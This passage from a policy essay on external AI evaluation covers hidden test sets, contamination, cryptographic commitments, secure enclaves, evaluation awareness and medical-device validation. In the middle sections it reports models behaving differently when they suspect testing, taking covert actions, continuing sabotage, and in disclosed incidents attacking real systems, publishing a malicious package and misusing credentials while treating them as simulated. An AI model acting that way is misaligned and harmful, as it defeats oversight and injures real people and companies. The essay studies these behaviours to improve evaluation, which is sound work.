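Developers generally accept outside evaluation in principle. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes it as a way to confirm safety claims and add independence "where appropriate". The companies' own safety policies contain similar qualifications, so the companies decide when outside evaluation is appropriate.

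Developers' main worry is security. An evaluator with deep access could leak trade secrets, carry knowledge to a competitor, or lose credentials that let a thief steal the model or remove its safeguards. The usual precautions are to limit access to what the task requires, record what evaluators do, and have them work on company machines at the company's offices. These measures are routine in banking and nuclear inspection, and they make it safer to grant AL3. They don't remove the risk, and a developer can reasonably refuse to send its most sensitive systems to an evaluator with weak security.

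Outside testing also takes staff time and can hold up a release. Standard contracts and a dedicated liaison reduce the work, and evaluators can test intermediate versions while training continues. Some delay is unavoidable because the final campaign has to wait for the final model. But incidents cause delays too. OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in temporarily slowed its model development and caused great cost and delay to its research.

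A third concern is that a court could order an AI company to hand over a red team's report, as one court ordered the American bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While evaluation is voluntary, only the companies that allow it take on this risk, which is an argument for requiring it of every company.

Some security measures conflict with a held-out test. A company that records evaluators' activity on its laptops can learn their methods and train the next model against them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both sides need privacy. Until technical tools can provide it cheaply, a regulator could split the work between two teams. One would work inside the company and examine logs, safeguards and the model's internals. The other would run the held-out campaign from outside, with logging off, using methods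 it had not used at that company before.

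## Whether to disclose the adversarial test set

Many evaluators keep an adversarial test set, a stored collection of inputs written to provoke misbehaviour, and run it on one model after another. They have to decide who may see it. If they publish it, developers can train on the inputs and attackers can copy the ones that work. But if they keep it secret, outsiders can't judge how much evidence a clean result provides, because the inputs might be easy, repetitive or unlike anything a customer would ask.

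Publishing a test set lets outsiders find problems that scores don't reveal. Because AdvBench and a similar suite, HarmBench, are public, Kaur could compare their prompts with 9,089 real requests from chatbot users. On one measure of similarity, the benchmark prompts averaged 0.18 with each other and 0.057 with the real requests. A clean result on either suite is therefore weak evidence about ordinary use, though the gap isn't necessarily a fault, since attack prompts ought to differ from ordinary ones.

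Disclosure could also help attackers. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a Canadian government department, warns that publishing everything about a jailbreak test would give attackers step-by-step instructions. The risk falls once the developer has fixed the fault, though the same attack may still work on other companies' models.

### How reuse spoils a test

A test set can lose its value even if nobody cheats. A model that misbehaves on 0.1% of inputs has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. If a developer tries 20 such versions, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The version that passes is no better than the others, but the developer may sincerely believe that the latest round of training worked. Testing that version again on 3,000 fresh inputs would produce at least one failure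 about 95% of the time.

The problem is worse if the developer learns which inputs caused failures. Training the model on those few inputs may be enough for it to pass the test without failures, even if the underlying fault remains.

Statisticians have studied this problem in data analysis, where a "holdout" is data that an analyst sets aside to check results. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 20,000 records, half of them held out. Each record had 10,000 variables with random values and a label chosen by coin toss, so no rule could predict the labels more than half the time. The analyst kept only the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, and combined 500 of them into a prediction rule. The rule was right 63% of the time on the holdout but only 50% of the time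 on fresh data.

Their remedy, the reusable holdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. For each question, the program compares the average on the training data with the average on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If not, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added. After it has returned a fixed number of these noisy figures, it stops answering. In the simulation, the accuracy it reported was within about four percentage points of the true accuracy.

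There is therefore no fixed limit on how many times someone can consult a test set. In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that expose overfitting grows no faster than roughly the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a stricter holdout that answers only yes or no.

The guarantee is of little direct use for very rare failures, because the data required grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. Limiting the error to 1 in 100,000 would take more than ten billion sessions. But a regulator can still use the underlying principle that a test set becomes less reliable as developers get information back from it.

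If the developer can submit up to 20 versions, learns only whether each one passed, and stops at the first pass, then every result before that pass is "fail". The developer learns nothing about particular inputs from these results, so it might as well have picked all 20 versions in advance. The evaluator can therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which for 20 versions doubles the number of clean trials required. Because the developer doesn't find out what went wrong, it needs separate practice inputs for finding and fixing faults.

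### Contamination and selective reporting

Companies have chosen among many versions of a model in practice. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the leaderboard let a few companies test versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The researchers want the leaderboard to publish every score permanently and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. Several of them worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, but their proposals would apply equally to every company.

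They also measured how much a developer gains from seeing the kind of questions a test contains. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Test inputs also end up in training data by accident, which is called contamination. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of it for roughly half of 31 models. Safety tests have the same problem. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish-language filter for harmful text, whose developers checked six public safety benchmarks against their own training data. Only four passed. The training data contained test questions from the PL-Guard benchmark, including the adversarial ones. The developers looked only for exact copies, so they would have missed any rewording. *Gate AI*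 (2026), a security vendor's paper, infers from how widely public collections of prompt injections circulate that they are almost certainly in the training data behind every modern detector.

A developer ought to train a model to resist known attacks. But if the training uses the prompts in the test set, the test measures only how well the training worked on those attacks, and a regulator also needs to know about others.

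Keeping a test set private reliably prevents only one kind of contamination, which is training on the test items themselves. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes four others. Training data may contain the documents that the items came from, later news of the answers, or many items built on the same pattern, and an agent may find the answers during the test.

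For the example claim, the pattern is probably the biggest worry. If every test session hides a password in a file called "credentials", a model could learn to leave such files alone and still misuse a token it finds in a chat log. The evaluator can check for this by varying file names and other incidental details and seeing whether the failure rate changes.

### Who could see the set

| Option | Who sees the inputs | Main advantage | Main weakness |
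|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Everyone | Anyone can criticise or repeat the test | Developers can train on the inputs, and attackers can copy them |
| Disclosure to the regulator alone | The regulator and whoever wrote the set | Officials can check the quality of the inputs | The public has to trust the regulator; if the developer wrote the set, it can still overfit |
| Custody by an independent body | The custodian | Every developer faces the same hidden test | Inputs can leak when the custodian runs them on a developer's servers |
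| Public sample, hidden remainder | Everyone sees the sample; the custodian sees the rest | Outsiders can judge what kind of inputs the set contains | Developers can train on the pattern |
| Release after retirement | Everyone, but later | Outsiders can check old results | Criticism comes too late for the release decision |
| Cryptographic commitment | Nobody new, until the evaluator opens it | Outsiders can later confirm that the set did not change | The inputs may still be poor |

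An evaluator can combine several of these approaches. Public bodies can also hold the test data. NIST's *FAQs* describe a voluntary programme in which the agency tests models on data it keeps private.

The industry consortium MLCommons runs AILuminate, a test of whether models give hazardous responses. According to *AILuminate* (2025), the test has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 official ones, divided equally among 12 kinds of hazard. Anyone can download a tenth of the practice prompts, and developers can ask for the rest. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret and has more in reserve for rotation. Developers can practise on their own machines with an open-source grader, then online with the private grader used for the official test.

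MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* reports that suppliers wrote one large pool of prompts, which was then split into practice and official sets. This makes overfitting easier to detect. Suppose a model fails on none of the practice prompts and 12 of the official ones. If each failure were equally likely to fall in either set, the chance of all 12 falling in the official set would be 1 in 4,096, so the developer has almost certainly overfitted to the practice prompts. But practice prompts from the same pool also teach a model the style of the official ones. The official set is also too small to rule out very rare failures. If the prompts count as independent trials, a model that passes all of them has an upper bound on its failure rate of about 1 in 4,000 overall, and 1 in 334 for any one hazard.

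Even hidden test sets become outdated. MLCommons (2026) reports that 26 benchmarks had a median longevity score of 5 out of 100 under the BenchRisk rating scheme. AILuminate scored 75, but MLCommons expects it to degrade too. MLCommons is building a system that records who wrote each prompt, when and why, and retires prompts for reasons such as no longer distinguishing between models. It intends to keep the methods public and the prompts private.

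Removing prompts that no longer distinguish between models works better for ranking models than for measuring how often they fail. If an evaluator drops every input on which all models behave well, the remaining inputs will overstate the failure rate. A test of the example claim should replace old sessions, whether or not any model failed on them, with new ones from the same range of conditions.

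How much of the test set to hide is unsettled. ISED argues that evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of it, because developers can use the public part to generate similar training data. Evaluators can also use the hidden part as a control, because a model that does much better on the public part has probably trained on it.

Testing the example claim would take hundreds of thousands of sessions, more than people could reasonably write by hand, so an evaluator would probably generate many of them with a program. The evaluator could publish the program so that outsiders can judge the tasks it produces. It could then wait until the developer has submitted the model before picking the random number that determines the actual sessions. The developer could still train on other sessions from the same program, so a clean result would be good evidence only for tasks of that kind.

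### Fixing the set before the test

A cryptographic commitment lets an evaluator keep a test set secret and later show that nobody altered it. Before testing, the evaluator puts the inputs in a file, adds a long random string, and runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a code of 64 characters. The evaluator publishes only the code. Changing one letter of the file would give a completely different code, and finding another file with the same code is infeasible. The random string stops outsiders from checking guesses about the contents against the code. After the test, the evaluator gives the file to the regulator, who recomputes the code and compares it with the published one.

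The file should also contain the scoring rules, the number of trials and the stopping rule, so that nobody can adjust them after seeing the results. If the evaluator hashes each input separately and then hashes the list of hashes, it can reveal some inputs without revealing the rest. A regulator could ask to see 100 inputs chosen at random, which the evaluator could then retire. If at least 3% of the set were worthless, the regulator would have at least a 95% chance of seeing one or more worthless inputs.

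A commitment proves only that the file existed when the evaluator published the code and has not changed since. The inputs may still be poor, the developer may have had a copy, and the evaluator may have tested a different model or misreported the results. An evaluator could also commit to 20 sets and open only one that gave a clean result, which brings back the 64% problem. A public register of every commitment would help here if evaluators had to account for the sets they never opened.

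### Hiding both the test and the model

Keeping a test set secret is hardest during the test itself, because evaluators usually send their inputs to the developer's own servers. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne describe a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs some information that the other wants to keep private. An evaluator may need the model's internals, which the developer wants to protect. The developer wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, but watching the evaluator's work to get that assurance can expose the test.

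A developer can promise not to log the test inputs, but evaluators have no good way to verify that it keeps the promise. MLCommons gets developers' permission before sending thousands of hazardous prompts, which would otherwise set off their abuse detection, but this could make the test traffic easier to identify. Concern about leaks is also why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" questions of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, and not on the fully private ones.

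Bucknall and colleagues consider three remedies: an intermediary that both sides trust, cryptographic proofs, and secure hardware. An intermediary needs no new technology, but the developer has to give up some control. As of March 2025, Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on proving cryptographically that a developer is not logging an evaluator's inputs.

Secure hardware has since made the most progress. It can provide an enclave, a protected computing environment whose memory stays encrypted so that even the company running the computer cannot read it. The enclave produces a signed hash of its software, which both sides can check before they send anything. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the test. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and releases only the results they agreed on.

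AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined ran an early trial of this. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours once everything was in place. But the trial was tiny. According to Trask and colleagues, it ran GPT-2, a model from 2019, on five rows of a biology dataset.

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (August 2026), Isaac, Messing and Lum announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial Google DeepMind model. The inputs included reserve AILuminate prompts that no model had processed before. AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, encrypted the prompts and graded the answers.

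The pilot still required a lot of trust in Google. An enclave protects its contents only if the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude, and here the cloud provider also owned the model. Google's services signed and verified the report of what software was running. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, so AVERI could not rule out that it could send the prompts elsewhere, but accepted the arrangement anyway. Trask and colleagues disclose these weaknesses and plan to work on them. Even so, the set-up probably protects well against accidental leaks, such as a forgotten log that later ends up in training data.

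They put the extra computing overhead below 5% and say that legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck. The pilot used one chip, but larger models would need many linked together. For the example claim, the simulated workspace and its stray password would also have to be inside the enclave. The signed hash cannot show that customers get the model that was tested unless the developer provides similar proof for its public service.

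Some people object to hiding tests from developers because developers know their own models best. After an audit by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can tell evaluators more about the model without seeing the test. That seems right for a final test, but sharing inputs freely makes more sense earlier on, when the aim is to find and fix faults.

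### What evaluators can always publish

The basic facts about a test can be public even when the inputs are not. A list of which of 3,000 inputs failed amounts to 3,000 yes-or-no answers, while the total number of failures carries less information than 12. A developer could still use the total by resubmitting the model many times and watching the number of failures fall, so the evaluator should withhold the total until submissions are over.

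The fields below draw partly on Kaur's reporting template and ISED's guidance. The entries describe an invented test of the example claim.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Counts | No failures in 400,000 sessions. The upper bound is about 1 in 108,000, allowing for two versions tried. |
| Trial unit | One agent session, with no task repeated |
| Origin of the inputs | A random sample of three months of customers' work, replayed in a simulated workspace |
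| Grader accuracy | Caught 59 of 59 staged logins; people read every flagged session |
| Versions tried | Two. Version A failed in nine sessions, and version B had fresh sessions. |
| Failures found and fixed | Version A used tokens from chat logs. The developer retrained it, and the fault did not recur in the test of version B. |
| History of the set | The regulator drew the sessions and had not used them before. Whether similar tasks were in the training data is unknown. |
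| Interests | The regulator paid the evaluator, which has no other contract with the developer |

Angulo and colleagues propose a disclosure form that accepts "unknown" as an answer, which is more useful than a blank. Independent coders checked 41 evaluation documents for them and found that none addressed all five routes of contamination, and only 13% reported how much effort the testers had put into drawing out the behaviour. These figures are rough because the coders often disagreed about when a question applied. A regulator should therefore try such a form on a few real reports before making it compulsory, and tighten the definitions wherever two readers fill it in differently.

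## When behaviour under test differs from behaviour in use

Any claim based on a number of tests assumes that the trials resemble actual use. If they don't, running more trials makes the result more precise but no more relevant.

Suppose customers use an agent for two kinds of work. Four sessions in five are coding, and one in five is maintenance on live services, where the agent often comes across passwords. The model never misuses a password while coding, but does so in 1 of every 1,000 maintenance sessions. An evaluator who runs 300,000 coding sessions finds no misuse and calculates an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on the misuse rate. The rate in use is 1 in 5,000, twenty times the limit in the example claim. The test would give the same result if the model misused a password in every maintenance session, which would make the overall rate 20%.

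A clean test of coding sessions doesn't rule out failure in every maintenance session. Even if maintenance made up only 1 session in 1,000, the overall failure rate could therefore be about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the limit. Kaur argues more generally that a clean result puts no limit on failures in use unless something links the tested inputs to the real ones.

Kaur's July 2026 comparison of two attack benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries suggests that results on such benchmarks are weakly linked to behaviour in ordinary use. The two benchmarks also differed from each other about as much as from the real queries, so passing both is little better as evidence about ordinary use than passing one.

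But the comparison is with ordinary traffic, so it doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble what attackers try. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle this, and thinks building one should come before enlarging the existing benchmarks. The measured gap is the relevant one for the example claim, which is about ordinary use.

### Test awareness

Even a test made of typical tasks can mislead if the model recognises it as a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that AI systems are losing several of the properties that make it possible to monitor them. In one test of a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini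 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

On the most pessimistic reading, the only sessions that count are those in which the model does not consider that it might be in a test. If a model completed 30,000 sessions without a failure but considered this possibility in 96% of them, only 1,200 would count, and the upper bound on its failure rate would rise from 0.01% to 0.25%. The evaluator would have to run about 7.5 million sessions to have enough left for the example claim. Adding sessions that the model recognises as tests would not help. As Kaur points out, if a model adopts a single policy whenever it infers that it is in a test, those sessions can reveal only that policy.

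This reading may be too harsh, because a model can consider that it is in a test and still behave as it otherwise would. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing reasoning about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Awareness therefore reduced the misbehaviour but left more than half of it. If awareness reduced failures in the 30,000 sessions by the larger of these two proportions, the upper bound for sessions without awareness would be about 0.018%, not 0.25%. Newer models may react more strongly than o3.

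Models can also suspect they are being tested when they aren't. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) note in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* that some models say they are in a simulation even in actual use. If a model did this in half of customers' sessions and never misbehaved in those sessions, the pessimistic bound for all use would be 0.125%.

Awareness of being tested might also make a model look worse. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that some misbehaviour is a performance for the researchers. In its experiments, training models to be more sycophantic also made them better at detecting the signs of a test. If a model misbehaves because it infers that researchers expect it to, a test will overstate its failure rate in use.

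The 4% reading may also be too lenient. It counts only the awareness that evaluators noticed, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's analysis of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, which found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5% and stated awareness at 0.8%.

The remaining 1,200 sessions are also not a random sample. A password left in the open may be what makes a session look like a test. The sessions that raised no suspicion could then be mostly those with no password to misuse, and finding no misuse in them would be almost no evidence that the model behaves well.

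A regulator therefore needs to know how much awareness changes behaviour, as well as how often it occurs. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge used readings of the model's internal activity to score transcripts for awareness that shaped a choice. The 43% figure is the share that scored 6 or more out of 10. According to cheema, the share was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema complains that the system card barely estimates how much, or in which direction, those choices changed the model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model spoke so often of being in a test.

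### Real systems treated as a simulation

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 show the opposite error. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but the models' actions reached real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. An unreleased research model tested whether its surroundings were real and wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped once it realised its mistake, but when Anthropic reran the episode, it usually carried on.

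The most serious case came close to the misbehaviour in the example claim. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

In July, Anthropic said the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. By September it thought this explanation was too generous. It had edited the evidence shown to Mythos 5 and rerun the model from points in the transcript. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise that the system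 was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

AISI found the same pattern after its own incident, in which testers had deliberately left internet access on. Järviniemi and colleagues took a summary of Mythos 5's work from just before it attacked a software maintainer's project, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When asked directly, the model increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person, but when allowed to resume the task, it continued the attack in every sample. Even after they added an instruction not to attack to the summary, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

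These reruns took place in a simulation, so test awareness may have affected them too. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often. They suspect that Opus 5.5 did better than earlier Claude models partly because it was more aware that the test might concern its alignment.

The incidents are a good reason not to let developers discount a test failure on the grounds that the model had written that nothing was real. Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while it was harming real companies. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model mentions a simulation. For the example claim, an unauthorised login should count as a failure whatever the model wrote beforehand.

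This rule may overstate the danger of some models. In Anthropic's simulated replication of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their rate on a real system could be lower. But the developer is best placed to show this by building a more convincing test, and until it does, the regulator has little reason to assume the lower rate.

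### Making tests more like use

One remedy is to build tests from real work, as OpenAI did when it replayed its staff's tasks. This makes the tasks more like those the model meets in use, but the model may still notice that the files or tools are simulated. Evaluators can check for this by showing a model real and simulated transcripts and asking it to tell them apart. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports that none of the models tested could reliably distinguish AISI's simulated sessions from real ones.

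Such a check needs a large sample to give a precise result. If a model classifies 50 out of 100 transcripts correctly, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, at 95% confidence. The result also applies only to the models and tasks in the check. A task can still look suspicious in a convincing workspace, and Souly lists test awareness and the range of scenarios among the remaining limitations.

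In related tests, AISI had models take over research work in which sabotage was already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. AISI advises caution in interpreting these rates because models are becoming more aware of tests and the scenarios cover few kinds of misbehaviour.

Evaluators can also tell the model that it is not being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a test of this approach on a model that researchers had built to produce a known marker whenever it recognised an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was deployed worked much less well, perhaps because a deployed model can still be tested. It's unclear whether the first statement would work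 on a leading commercial model, which might not believe it. If evaluators used the statement routinely, descriptions of the practice would end up in training data, and later models might learn to treat the statement as a sign of a test.

### Reading and altering internal activity

Researchers can look for signs of test awareness in a model's internal activity, as Heidari and colleagues did for six open models. They took 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair describing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and averaged the differences in internal activity between the two to get a direction. They could then measure how far along this direction the model's activity fell for any other prompt.

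Given one random test prompt and one random real prompt, this probe could tell which was which more than 70% of the time at some layer of each model, compared with 50% for guessing. That is evidence of an internal difference, but the probe is far too inaccurate to use for deciding which sessions a regulator should count.

The probe's scores also didn't match what the models wrote. A grader found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, and the probe's scores predicted the exceptions hardly better than a random direction did. The probe may be detecting awareness that the models don't express, or it may be detecting some other difference between benchmark questions and real conversations, such as their style.

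Altering the activity gives more direct evidence, because researchers can see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that pushing the activity of Llama-3.1-8B along a similar direction made it worse at telling tests from actual use and modestly reduced its accuracy on other tasks. Random changes of the same strength did not reproduce the effects found on three other tasks, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain those effects. Apollo Research reports that some kinds of misbehaviour increased when Anthropic suppressed such activity in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

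Altering internal activity is still an unreliable method. In the experiment with the marker, it worked less well than changing the prompt. Heidari and colleagues could make models mention tests more often but not consistently less often, partly because the models rarely mentioned them to begin with. When the researchers altered the activity too strongly, Qwen3-32B sometimes returned nothing.

An evaluator could account for a model behaving differently under test by running the same tasks with the model unaltered, with its test awareness suppressed, and with a random change of equal strength. Suppose 10,000 sessions in each condition produce 10, 40 and 12 failures respectively. Suppressing test awareness roughly quadrupled the failure rate, and damage to the model explains little of the increase, since the random change added only 2 failures. The regulator should base its upper bound on the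 failure rate on the 40 failures, and bear in mind that the suppression may have been incomplete. For very rare failures, the evaluator would have to make this comparison on tasks that provoke them more often.

Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need to do more than chat with a model. Unless they can edit its reasoning or read its internal activity, they can't easily tell whether it behaves well in general or only in tests. Apollo Research wants them to have the model's raw reasoning and internal activity, permission to retrain it, and versions with weaker safeguards. If a developer has a tool for suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested, Apollo Research thinks outside evaluators should get an equivalent one. It also thinks they should have the same access as the developer's own evaluators unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

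Apollo Research also says that, without such access, evaluators must assume that awareness is always present and materially affects every test. This goes further than the evidence, which shows effects of very different sizes. But equal access is worthwhile even if awareness matters only sometimes. A developer who supports a claim with results from an altered model is asking the regulator to trust a method that an outsider with only chat access cannot repeat.

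### Whether tests need a causal theory

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) doubt that any benchmark can give regulators the assurance they want. They argue that crash tests work because a causal theory connects the test to other crashes. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them in slower crashes, where it decelerates less. Drug trials similarly rely on theories about which patient traits, such as weight, affect how a drug works.

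Deep learning, the technique behind current AI models, has no equivalent theory. Training adjusts billions of numbers to exploit any pattern that helps, and nobody knows which features of an input the model will rely on. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with a list of safe and dangerous requests, in which every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help". A toy that refuses any request with that word passes the test perfectly, but it could still answer a request for bomb-making instructions that doesn't contain it. They conclude that a benchmark of any size might not indicate how a model will behave in future.

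Stanovsky and colleagues are right that a regulator needs some theory to extend a result from one range of inputs to another. For example, the results of the agent tested only on coding don't help predict how it will handle maintenance. But a random sample of actual use needs much less theory. A large enough sample of what children ask the toy would include dangerous requests without the word "help", and the upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour would be valid even if nobody understood the model. Drug trials also depend on representative samples, and Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that approved drugs can have side effects for unknown reasons.

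Replaying a random sample of real sessions therefore answers part of the objection, for the customers and the period that the sample covers. It doesn't cover new kinds of use, and it fails if the model treats the replay differently from the original. Realism checks can detect some of these differences. Experiments that alter a model's internal activity come closest to supplying the missing theory, because they change one factor and measure the effect. But the effect varies from model to model, and researchers have no equivalent of the crash-test equation that would let them calculate how a new model will behave.

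Stanovsky and colleagues would require human approval wherever deep learning makes high-risk decisions, and clear warnings about possible failures in low-risk uses. Approving every step of an agent's work would remove much of the reason for using one, but a narrower approval requirement would suit the example claim. A conventional access-control program could block any login the customer had not approved, and engineers could test that program without predicting what the model will do.

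## How medical device software is validated, and where the method stops

Makers of medical devices have long relied on controls outside the software to limit harm when it fails. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews their evidence. It has authorised, for example, IDx-DR, an AI system that checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes.

### From intended use to risk class

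A review starts with the intended use, meaning the purpose, users and conditions for which the regulator approves a product. IDx-DR is approved only to examine photographs from one model of camera, in adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with eye damage from diabetes. If the photographs are good enough, it recommends either seeing an eye specialist or being screened again in 12 months.

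A device's risk class, from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk), depends largely on its intended use. Most Class II devices reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. According to the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, an AI device can qualify by comparison with a device that doesn't use AI if the two have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. No final version of the guidance seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

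IDx-DR had no equivalent on the market, so the FDA reviewed it through De Novo, a route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and put it in Class II in 2018. Class III devices usually need premarket approval, the most demanding route.

### Assuming that the software will fail

Manufacturers analyse hazards under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks. They list the ways a device could hurt someone, estimate the probability and severity of each harm, add controls, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They can split the probability of harm into the chance that a dangerous situation arises and the chance that it then injures someone.

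Software is hard to fit into this calculation. A valve wears out at a rate that engineers can measure, but a software fault is a design mistake present from the start, and it causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. IEC 62304, the standard for developing and maintaining medical software, requires manufacturers to set the probability of a software failure to 1 when they classify their software. According to the explanatory notes in its 2015 amendment, this is because there is no consensus on how to estimate that probability with traditional statistics.

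The standard has three safety classes, A to C, based on how badly a software failure could injure someone after accounting for controls outside the software. Higher classes require more detailed design documents and more checks on the software's individual parts.

Suppose the software in an infusion pump could order a tenfold overdose. The manufacturer assumes that it will. A separate mechanical valve should then cut off the flow, but the valve fails 1 time in 10,000, and 1 in 10 such overdoses would injure the patient. The estimated probability of injury is 1 × 1/10,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 100,000. All of the reduction comes from the valve and the chance that an overdose causes no injury, because the software is assumed to fail.

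Compliance with IEC 62304 is evidence that a manufacturer followed a disciplined process and planned for failure. It doesn't certify that the software rarely fails, which people often miss when they cite medical software as a precedent. A manufacturer who used something like the example claim to argue for a lower safety class would get no credit for it.

### What 299 passes can show

Manufacturers also have to verify that a device meets its specification. For many physical properties, they choose the sample size by setting a confidence level and a reliability level. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of units meet a requirement, they must test 299 units and see no failures. In these terms, the example claim is 99.999% reliability at 95% confidence, which requires 299,572 sessions with no failures.

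Manufacturers typically use this method to test the seals on sterile packaging, the glued joints in a catheter, and whether an injector delivers its full dose. They require higher reliability where a failure could do more harm. A minor defect might need only 90% reliability, which takes 29 passes. The FDA's quality rules don't fix these levels, but a manufacturer must be able to justify its choice.

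A manufacturer can test far fewer units if it measures how close each one came to failing. If the strength of a catheter joint follows a bell curve, testing 30 joints is enough for 95% confidence in 99% reliability, as long as their average strength is at least about 3.1 standard deviations above the required minimum. The smaller sample is enough only if the bell curve holds in the tail, an assumption that Levy and Perl's proposed certificates also relied on. This method doesn't work for the example claim, because an unauthorised login either happens or doesn't.

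Sampling is a suitable way to test software only when something varies between trials. If a conventional program always responds to a button the same way, pressing it 299 times repeats one test. Sampling makes more sense for a wireless link with unpredictable delays, or for an algorithm that reads scans, where each patient can be a trial.

### The IDx-DR trial

Meeting a specification doesn't show that a device works for patients. The main evidence on whether IDx-DR works came from a trial at ten American primary care sites, which Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues published in 2018. They froze the software before the trial and enrolled 900 people with diabetes. An independent reading centre diagnosed the same people from more detailed images, without seeing IDx-DR's results.

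The main analysis covered 819 people. The reading centre found more than mild disease in 198 of them, and IDx-DR detected 173 of those, a sensitivity (the share of ill people detected) of 87.4%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. Both results exceeded the targets the researchers had set in advance, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. However, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 82% to 92%, so the true figure could be slightly below 85%.

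IDx-DR therefore missed about one in eight people with the disease, which is about 12,600 times the failure rate in the example claim. That rate is tolerable in a screening test because many people with diabetes don't get regular eye examinations, so the alternative is often no screening. The disease also usually develops over years, so a second screening has a good chance of catching what the first one missed. A false alarm leads only to a visit to a specialist.

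Even if IDx-DR had been right about all 819 people in the trial, the upper bound on its error rate would still have been about 1 in 274. Its approval is a precedent for carefully measuring a substantial error rate and deciding that the benefits outweigh it, but not for accepting that an error almost never happens.

### Independent test data and planned changes

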